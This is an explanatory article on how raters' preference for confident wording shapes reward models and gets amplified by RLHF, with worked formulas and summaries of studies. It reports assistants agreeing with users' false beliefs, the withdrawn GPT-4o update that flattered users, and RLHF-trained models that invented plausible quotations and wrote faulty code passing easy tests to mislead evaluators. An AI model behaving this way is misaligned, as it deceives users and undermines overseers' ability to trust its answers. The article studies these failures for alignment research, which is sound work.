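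Changing a verdict can be reasonable, since most of these pairs have no settled answer and a judge meant to predict people's preferences has some reason to listen when a person states one. But a judge that drops nine verdicts in ten when someone merely disagrees adds very little judgment of its own. Wu didn't put the human participants under the same pressure, so the experiment can't show whether people would have held out longer. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of them is among the leading models of late 2026, which may change their verdicts less readily.

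A company can also avoid this pressure, since an automated judge normally gives its verdict without anyone arguing back. The risk is greater when the material already contains an opinion. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure it was Deledda" before asking the question, the judge reads that along with the two answers. Wu's experiment didn't test opinions in the user's message, which a judge would read before making its choice.

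## How a lean in the labels grows during training

If 60% of raters choose the more assertive of two equally good answers, the finished assistant can, under standard assumptions, sound assertive 88% or even 98% of the time. The increase comes from the two stages of training that follow labelling.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena also uses to rank chatbots. Every answer gets a score, r, and the chance that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

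chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function, written as σ in the earlier regressions. A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training works in the other direction, from labels to scores. The company adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. With plenty of labels on one pair of answers, the best fit is:

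r_A − r_B = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. To see how tone enters, suppose the score has two parts:

r = quality + t × assertiveness

Assertiveness is 1 for a firm answer and 0 for a hedged one, so the reward tilt, t, is the difference in score between a firm answer and an equally good hedged one. If 60% of raters prefer the firm answer, t is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that raising the share who prefer it from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the difference in scores.

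### How many errors raters need to catch

The answers in a real pair are rarely equally good. Suppose one is assertive and wrong, like the Deledda answer, and the other is hedged and right. A rater catches the error with probability d and then picks the right answer. A rater who misses the error picks the assertive answer with probability c. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability:

(1 − d) × c

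Suppose raters compare a firm but wrong answer with a correct, less firm one. They catch the error in a share d of comparisons and then choose the correct answer. When they miss it, they choose the firm answer a share c of the time. They therefore choose the wrong answer in c(1 − d) of comparisons, which is more than half whenever d is below 1 − 1/(2c). If c is 65%, raters favour the wrong answer unless they catch at least 23% of the errors. If c is 55%, they need to catch only 9%, and if c is 100%, they need to catch half.

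Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 24.6% of authoritative answers, while their raters marked such errors in only 2.2%. By this rough estimate, the raters caught at most about 9% of the errors. They judged one answer at a time, and seeing two contradictory answers might prompt more people to check.

Raters also see pairs in which the firm answer is right and the hedged one is wrong. If they catch errors equally often in both kinds of pair, the firm answer wins with probability d + (1 − d) × c. Fitting both kinds of pair together gives separate bonuses for being right and for sounding sure. Here are the results when c is 65%.

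| Errors caught | Firm, wrong answer beats hedged, right one | Firm, right answer beats hedged, wrong one | Bonus for being right | Bonus for sounding sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.5% | 68.5% | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 23% | 50% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 39% | 79% | 0.89 | 0.44 |

When raters catch more errors, the bonus for being right quadruples, but the bonus for sounding sure shrinks only slightly. Even careful raters can therefore leave the reward model with a sizeable bias toward confident answers. It would still score a firm answer higher than a hedged version of the same answer, including when the assistant is guessing.

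### Voting before training

If a company trains on the majority verdict of several raters, a shared lean gets worse, as in the earlier example of votes for Deledda. Even with only five independent raters who each have a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. In log-odds, the lean nearly doubles from 0.405 to 0.77 before any training begins. It would stay at 0.405 if the company trained on the five separate labels instead.

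The result is the reverse of the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem, in which larger groups do better because each independent voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that people can be reliable in general and still be wrong more often than right on particular kinds of question, such as cases where lying witnesses seem honest.

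Raters may be in that position. For example, they might pick the right answer 70% of the time on four fifths of pairs, but only 40% on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer sounds more confident.

| | One rater | Majority of five | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 70% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Pairs with a misleading tone | 40% | 32% | nearly 0% |
| All pairs | 64% | 73% | about 80% |

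Voting makes the labels more accurate overall but more one-sided on the misleading pairs, the ones that train the reward model to favour wrong answers stated firmly. A company that checked only the average accuracy would therefore think voting had worked.

### From scores to answers

When the company trains the assistant on the reward model, the standard aim is to maximise:

average reward − penalty × distance from the starting model

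The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started. If training finds the best possible solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the optimisation strength. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.2 means a strength of 5. Many other papers use β for the penalty itself, so in those papers a high β means weak optimisation.

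When a firm answer and a hedged one are equally good, training multiplies the odds of the firm one by e^(β × t). With a tilt t of 0.405 and a strength β of 5, this factor is about 7.6. An assistant that starts with an even mix of firm and hedged answers ends up giving the firm one 88% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the strength, again starting from an even mix.

| Optimisation strength | 53% of raters prefer the firm answer | 60% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
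|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| 5 | 65% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 77% | 98% | 99.9999% |

The assistant reproduces the raters' split at a strength of 1 and exaggerates it at higher strengths. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that typical penalties are between 0.01 and 0.1, which means strengths of 10 to 100. The paper's formula also applies to direct preference optimisation, so a company can't avoid the exaggeration by skipping the reward model.

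The same arithmetic magnifies the effect of how many errors raters catch. In the earlier example, the firm, wrong answer won 58.5% of comparisons when raters caught 10% of errors, and 39% when they caught 40%. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give that answer or the hedged, right one, training at a strength of 5 leads it to give the wrong answer 85% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. When the wrong answer wins about half of its comparisons, a modest improvement in checking could decide which answer the assistant learns to give.

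Slocum and colleagues note that exaggerating the majority's preference can be useful when raters disagree because of random mistakes, since it removes some of the noise, much as a vote does. They cite a disagreement rate of 37% in the hh-rlhf dataset, much of which researchers attribute to random noise. Training that copied such a split exactly would also copy the mistakes. But the formula exaggerates a 60% preference equally whether raters chose the better answers or the more firmly worded ones.

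The result also depends on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, even at a strength of 1, the assistant reproduces raters' preferences only if it began with an even mix. If it starts out firm 80% of the time and raters are evenly split, the firm and hedged versions get the same score, so it stays firm 80% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the hedged version, it still ends up firm 73% of the time. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the starting model never gives one of the answers, and no amount of reward can make it start. Unbiased labels therefore won't necessarily correct an assistant that was already too assertive.

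### A measured example with familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar lean for another feature of style, familiarity. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they argue that raters prefer familiar, predictable text, partly because people tend to find text more truthful when it is easy to read. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured familiarity by the probability that a language model without RLHF gave to each answer's wording.

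The more predictable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on familiarity was 0.57 when measured with one language model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and an answer with ordinary wording may also be clearer.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, the familiarity bonus goes into the reward in the same way as the assertiveness bonus above. Among equally useful answers, the assistant's new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to the power of:

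1 + familiarity weight ÷ penalty

If the weight and the penalty are both 0.1, the power is 2, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The researchers use this to explain why assistants keep telling the same few jokes. Their example involves familiar wording rather than firm wording, but it supports the idea that a preference unrelated to correctness can enter the reward and then grow.

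### When training increases a behaviour

The calculations so far compare two answers with fixed scores. A real assistant can give an enormous number of answers, and the firm ones range from excellent to terrible. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a behaviour more common across all these answers. They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their results about optimisation apply to any feature of an answer that someone can score, including tone.

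Their Theorem 1 gives the exact change. Each answer has a weight, e^(β × reward), and training makes a feature more common if answers with more of that feature tend to have higher weights. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have it:

change = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with it − average weight without it) ÷ average weight of all answers

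In the example with a strength of 5, the weights are 7.6 and 1 and p is 50%, which again gives a rise of 38 points. The term p × (1 − p) means that training has little effect on something the starting model almost always or almost never does. If the starting model was firm only 1% of the time, the same weights would raise that to just 7%.

Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation, where the rule is simpler. Assertiveness increases if firm answers have a higher average reward than hedged ones. (Across many prompts, what matters is the average of this effect, with more weight on prompts where the starting model uses both styles.)

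The simple rule can fail under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest scores. Suppose every firm answer scores 1, while 99% of hedged answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Firm answers have a much higher average, and at a strength of 1 their share rises from 50% to 70%. But at a strength of 5, the few high-scoring hedged answers outweigh all the others, and the share of firm answers falls below 1%. The opposite could happen if a few firm answers had very high scores. To predict the result of heavy training, a company needs to look at the best-scoring answers of each kind as well as the averages.

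### Which labels produce a tilt

These results take the reward as given. In Theorems 4 and 5, Shapira and colleagues trace it back to the raters. They write about agreement, but the proofs only require answers to be divided into two groups, which could equally be firm and hedged. Only comparisons between a firm answer and a hedged one show whether raters prefer one group to the other.

Theorem 4 assumes that the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The difference in rewards for each mixed pair then equals the log-odds of the firm answer winning. Averaging this difference over all mixed pairs gives the difference between the two groups' average rewards. The reward model therefore gives firm answers a higher average reward exactly when their average log-odds of winning are above zero.

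Training can at first make an assistant less assertive even when firm answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of firm answers beat hedged ones 60% of the time, but the other 10% contain such obvious errors that they win only 1% of the time. Firm answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, because a 1% chance has log-odds of −4.6, which outweighs many narrow wins. Training would at first make this assistant slightly less assertive, while a company that measured only how often firm answers win would predict the opposite.

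Real preferences don't fit the model perfectly. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Theorem 5 allows for such misfits. If every chance of winning in a mixed pair lies between δ and 1 − δ, both for the raters and for the reward model, then:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − average misfit ÷ [δ × (1 − δ)]

If the average log-odds are 0.405 and all chances are between 20% and 80%, the theorem guarantees a tilt towards firm answers when the reward model's predictions differ from the raters' true preferences by less than about 6.5 percentage points on average. With a larger misfit, a tilt is possible but not guaranteed. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour one group and the best-fitting reward model favours the other.

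### Testing the prediction on agreement

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to see how common such tilts are. In each prompt, a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges what the assistant has just said. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models of different sizes.

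On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user, and on the rest they scored the corrections higher. The share was similar for all the reward models, so using a larger one did not reduce the problem in this test. A single average over all the prompts would have hidden the difference between them.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicted behaviour using best-of-N selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This matches the theory, though the experiment tested selection among finished answers, not training. In a separate comparison, a model agreed more with false beliefs after RLHF than before it.

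Best-of-N selection can exaggerate even a slight preference for firm answers, because it picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. If half of an assistant's answers are firm and half are hedged, and only tone affects the score, the best of four will be hedged only when all four are, which happens 6% of the time. In practice, other differences between answers would usually affect the score more than a slight preference for firmness.

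Tone may also have affected the measured tilt towards agreement. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and the instructions for agreement told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong. Those answers may therefore have sounded surer or more encouraging. Shapira and colleagues accept that reward models may favour assertiveness or fewer hedges, and they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. So the 30% to 40% figure measures a mix of agreement and style. The paper also derives a penalty, discussed in a later section, that would stop training from increasing agreement.

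### Training on corrupted labels

A company might hope to detect bad labels by testing its reward model. The usual test is accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose in a separate set of pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu examined how well this works by swapping the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in hh-rlhf. Wu then trained reward models on the results and tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

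Wu also recorded the *reward margin*, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that swapping 16% of the labels would halve the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for a model with 2 billion parameters would take 33%. Accuracy barely changed over much of this range.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
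|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, random label errors can shrink the difference between two answers' reward scores without changing accuracy. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer. If we swap a fifth of the labels at random, its share falls to 68%, and the difference in scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. That difference has almost halved, but the same answer still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. The labels carry no information about which answer was better only when the share reaches 50%.

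Randomly swapping labels raised the correlation between an answer's length and its reward from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The reward model relied more on a superficial feature as the labels became less informative. Wu tracked 13 such features, including punctuation and the number of list items, but not assertiveness.

Which pairs were mislabeled mattered as much as how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left much of it intact. Raters are probably easiest to sway on close calls, so errors caused by tone could be concentrated where they do the most damage. However, Wu reversed all of the close pairs, which distorts the labels far more than a 60% preference for firm wording would.

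Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers each, and judged the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped did no better than choosing at random. But its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a company watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

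Most of these runs tested random noise, so the figures of 16% and 33% don't show how much shared bias a reward model can tolerate. A shared lean may be even harder to notice, because Wu's test labels were free of the added errors, whereas a company normally tests its reward model on labels from the same raters who supplied the training data. If those raters choose the firmer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that has learned to favour firmness will correctly predict 60% of their choices on such pairs, compared with only 50% for one that ignores tone, so the company would have reason to pick the biased model.

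### Limits of the idealised model

The formulas describe the end point of perfect training. Shapira and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of labels, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and an optimiser that finds the exact best solution. Companies have limited data and stop training long before that point, so an assistant trained with a penalty of 0.1 may not move as far as the table shows for a strength of 10.

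The effect of the optimisation strength also depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the strength. The worked examples keep the reward in log-odds, but a company might rescale it before training, and a penalty from one project would then have a different effect in another.

A real reward model also has to apply what it learns to millions of answers it has never seen. It may extend a preference for assertive answers from factual questions, where tone misled raters, to requests where raters had no such preference. Or it may learn that assertiveness suits some questions and not others. A formula with a single number for assertiveness can't represent either possibility.

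Errors in labels aren't spread evenly either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found noisy labels in public preference datasets, whatever their source, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts tend to produce more disagreement. The pull of tone, c, and the chance of catching an error, d, probably also vary from question to question. A dataset's average could be well above the threshold while raters still favoured confident errors on the hardest questions.

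The formulas leave out some effects that could make matters worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an assistant's score on its own reward model kept rising after its score on a larger, more trusted reward model had begun to fall. Strong optimisation can find flaws in a reward that didn't come from the raters.

If firm answers have a higher average reward and the starting model sometimes gives them, weak optimisation should make them more common. The size of the change is harder to predict, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say researchers still need to measure how large such effects are in actual RLHF systems.

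## What reward models and trained assistants show

If raters mark down hedged answers, a reward model trained on their labels should give a hedged answer a lower score than the same answer stated plainly. An assistant trained on that reward model should then hedge less without being right more often. The first prediction is easy to test because anyone can use a public reward model to score both versions of an answer. Testing the second requires comparing an assistant before and after training, with as little else changed as possible.

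### Scores for hedged and plain answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports an early test on a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The researchers asked for the capitals of various countries and scored replies that consisted only of an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

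By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged versions would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The preference for plain texts in this reward model's training labels is much weaker. In its four training datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the test, since raters would rarely have seen a reply that stopped before naming the city.

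Phrases of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters in these datasets seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked expressed certainty. This dislike of doubt still favours assistants that sound sure, because readers take plain sentences as confident. In an experiment using hard trivia questions, 25 participants relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

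The dataset figures don't control for quality, and hedged answers may have been worse. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed. They took questions with known answers from four test sets and compared the phrasing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

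The researchers tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a public leaderboard.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer is hedged | How often a hedged wrong answer beats a plain wrong one, across the four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 27–39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 3–24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 1–10% |
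| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 2–10% |

The first row is the reward model that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined, and the newer models penalise hedges more heavily. The comparison makes the old model look somewhat better than it is, because it did no better than chance on a related set of maths problems and so had less accuracy to lose. AllenAI's model scored hedged wrong answers higher on one of the four test sets, so the penalty isn't universal.

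The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On every test set, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one at least 93% of the time when it could identify that answer, and at least 87% of the time when it couldn't.

Length alone is unlikely to explain why the hedge lowered the four newer models' accuracy by 23 to 31 points. Some newer reward models do penalise long answers, but the hedge adds only seven words. In a separate test on maths problems, Fein and colleagues used right answers that were about 300 words longer than the originals, and the same four models' accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points.

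### Scores for a stated number

An assistant can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added confidence scores to the answers in RewardBench, a test set of nearly 3,000 pairs of answers in which one is labelled better. They included an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 and gave each answer a random low score (0 to 3) or high score (7 to 10).

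On the original pairs, the reward model ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 2,737 cases and the worse one higher in 231. When the better answer had a low number and the worse one a high number, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in 1,754 cases and the better one higher in 1,198.

The researchers then compared two copies of each answer, one of which had the high number. For the better answers, the copy with the high number won by 2,884 to 89. This may not be a fault, because a good answer deserves a high number. The damaging result is that the copy with the high number also won for the worse answers, by 2,598 to 374.

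Leng and colleagues repeated the test on 14 more models. Some were assistants that had been trained directly on preferences and can also serve as reward models. They also ran the test without the instruction asking for a rating. The table shows the share of worse answers whose high-confidence copy won, for six of the 15 models.

| Model | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 94% | 87% |
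| ArmoRM | 87% | 53% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 59% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 67% | 39% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 59% | 62% |
| UltraRM-13b | 55% | 48% |

With the instruction, all 15 models favoured the high number. Without it, the bias was weaker in most and reversed in StableLM. "Worse" in RewardBench doesn't always mean factually wrong, so a high number wasn't always a mistake.

The reward models can't have learned to favour high confidence scores directly from raters' responses to lines like "Confidence: 9", because preference datasets rarely contain such lines, as Leng and colleagues point out. The models may have learned to penalise hedged wording and extended that to numbers. Or they may have learned from ordinary text that high scores go with good work, since a reward model normally starts as a language model. Public preference data also includes some labels from language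 models rather than people. The tests show that reward models favour stated confidence, but not how much of this came from raters.

### From the reward model to the assistant

Leng and colleagues also trained assistants and measured their *expected calibration error*. They grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. Ben, the overconfident rater from the first section, was off by 2, 14 and 24 points at his three levels of confidence, an average error of about 13 points.

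The paper says ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but its results are mixed. Calibration error fell in nine of the 12 tests of Llama 3 8B (six subjects, each with two prompt styles). For Mistral 7B, it rose in eight, mostly by very little.

A second version of the training gives a cleaner test. A quarter of its single-turn prompts asked the assistant to rate its confidence, so the reward model scored those ratings too. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The sums below are for Llama 3 8B when it answered without explaining its reasoning.

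| Test | Before RLHF: accuracy, confidence | Ordinary RLHF: accuracy, confidence | RLHF with confidence ratings: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 72%, 93% | 76%, 94% | 77%, over 99% |
| Common misconceptions | 41%, 87% | 47%, 89% | 44%, 99% |
| Professional knowledge | 48%, 91% | 50%, 91% | 50%, over 99% |

Ordinary RLHF barely changed the model's stated confidence, and its calibration error fell because accuracy rose. But when the reward model also scored the confidence ratings, the assistant learned to rate itself near the maximum every time, even on professional questions it got right only half the time. Users couldn't use such uniform ratings to tell which answers were more likely to be right. Correcting the reward model reduced the overconfidence, which is good evidence that the reward model had been causing it.

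Mistral's error rose in only six of the 12 tests under the same treatment. Its training used a penalty of 0.05 for drifting from the starting model, compared with 0.01 for Llama. The formulas in the previous section predict that a stronger penalty weakens the effect, though the two runs also differed in other ways.

*Relying on the Unreliable* offers the best comparison of wording, because it looked at models from the same family at different stages. Early GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than phrases of certainty before RLHF, while the later versions used more phrases of certainty. This is better evidence than Hosking and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with Command, which come from different companies. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the Llama 2 chat models had also been fine-tuned on example answers. Of nine finished assistants from 2023, six used significantly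 more phrases of certainty than hedges, but Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant leaned towards hedges.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believed trained assistants more, which none of these earlier experiments did. In its reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Each of 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether a model had been trained with RLHF.

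The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. For programming, they instead used an automatic reward, given when the model's program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In all three cases, RLHF raised the share of answers that people accepted by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy hardly changed. The table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
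|---|---|---|
| Reading: model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. In the first reading experiment, their verdicts on these answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. More evaluators also accepted wrong answers with complete confidence after the models were trained, although the payments discouraged people from admitting they were unsure.

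Tone seems to have been a small part of this. The trained models invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for one answer, whereas the original models sometimes changed sides halfway through. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that mistakes in the set-up produced much of the effect. They found that the code cut the passages so short during training that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in around 87% of cases. The reward models never saw the passages. In those cases, the model could learn only to sound plausible, because it couldn't work out the right answer and wasn't penalized for a wrong one.

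The critics' full account on ICLR Blogposts describes a rerun of the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning, and the whole passage available to both the assistant and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the critics shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but the original pattern of accuracy falling as reward rose did not return. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The critics reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

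*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many companies cut long texts in training, and that it deliberately hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

That defence is only partly convincing, because a hurried rater catches some errors, while a reward model that can't see the passage has no direct way to catch any. Wen and colleagues' reading experiments are best treated as the extreme case of the previous section's error-catching calculation, in which the reward carries almost no information about which answers are right. The experiments do show that the trained models fooled people, but not that RLHF normally has this effect. The rerun suggests that accuracy can improve a lot when the reward model can see the evidence.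 The programming result is less doubtful, since the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known feedback failure in a commercial assistant had a different source. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

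The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users reacting to answers in their own conversations. Unlike a contractor comparing answers to somebody else's question, a user who has just been praised has a personal reason to press thumbs-up. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. These changes were suspected causes unrelated to ratings, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

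Neither statement mentions overstated confidence, so the episode is evidence that human approval can make an assistant worse, but not that raters' preference for firm wording does. A flattering assistant could even sound less sure than before if it backs down whenever the user objects.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. An update that made ChatGPT too assertive could pass in the same way, because users who like confident answers will also like them in a trial.

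A reward model can be sycophantic even without training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Causes that need no rater

An assistant would give some wrong answers with confidence even if raters had no biases. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of such questions wrong when it answers them.

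Pretraining explains the models' errors better than their confident tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, base models hedged more than the finished models, so something after pretraining made them sound surer.

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. Most of the popular ones give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An assistant with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions will score about 30 if it guesses and zero if it says it doesn't know. A company that picks the highest-scoring version will keep picking guessers, even if no one there likes a confident tone.

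Training on automatically checked answers can create the same incentive more directly. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than declining to answer. Such training can also produce answers that mislead people. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from two easy tests, with no rater involved, and the model still learned to write faulty programs that looked correct.

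These causes should affect an assistant's answers differently. A benchmark or automatic checker that reads only the final answer encourages guessing, whether or not the guess begins with "I'm not sure". Raters who dislike hedges penalize that phrase. So an assistant that often guesses but says it is guessing was probably shaped more by tests and checkers. If an assistant stops hedging but remains just as willing to decline to answer, raters or the reward model are more likely the cause. In practice these effects are hard to separate, because companies combine several rewards, and an assistant may drop a hedge simply because it adds nothing to the score.

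### How often current assistants guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience that lets a model decline to answer. A model's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions it answered wrongly divided by the number it either answered wrongly or declined. In the late-2026 results, the rate ran from 4% to 59% across leading models. If some models can guess that rarely, frequent guessing isn't inevitable in language models.

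A high rate doesn't show that a company's raters are easily swayed by confidence. The companies don't publish their preference labels, and their models differ in training text, automatic rewards and instructions about when to decline. The test also measures only whether a model answers, so a model that hedged every wrong answer could get the same rate as one that stated them all confidently.

The rate is also a slightly awkward measure of guessing because it leaves out lucky guesses. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 400 questions, guesses on 200 of them and gets 50 right. It guessed half the time, but its rate is 150 out of 350, or 43%. And a high rate doesn't always mean many errors. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 6% of all questions, slightly fewer than a model that answers only 40% correctly and has a rate of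 11%.

To find out what raters contribute, a company could collect two sets of labels on the same answers, one with the original wording and one with the differences in tone edited out. It could then train a copy of the same assistant on each set and compare how often the two copies guess and hedge. Leng and colleagues' experiment is the closest to this, but it changed what the reward model scored rather than what the raters saw.

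## What reduces the effect, and at what cost

Researchers have tested remedies at every stage, from the rating interface to the training reward. Some try to keep tone from influencing the labels. Others try to correct for biased labels later, which requires a separate way to tell when confidence was justified.

### Helping raters check

Tone decides fewer labels when raters catch more errors. A company can encourage checking by mixing in pairs whose right answer it already knows and telling raters afterwards how they did. In Sah and colleagues' weight task, free feedback shrank the advantage of confident advisers until it was no longer statistically significant. But if the firm answer is wrong in most of the test pairs, raters may learn to distrust firm answers everywhere. Firm answers should be right about as often in the test pairs as in the real work, so that raters learn how well tone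 predicts correctness in that work.

The bonus for accuracy in *Bias in the Loop* made no difference, and a small bonus may not make up for the time a check takes. A rater who could earn $15 an hour on other tasks gives up 75 cents by spending three minutes on a check. If the check raises the chance of a correct label from 60% to 95%, the bonus for a correct label has to be at least $2.14 to make up for that loss. If the company knows the answer to only one pair in 20, and raters can't tell which, the bonus on that pair has to be about $43. Paying raters for the three minutes would be cheaper, but it wouldn't guarantee that they spend the time checking.

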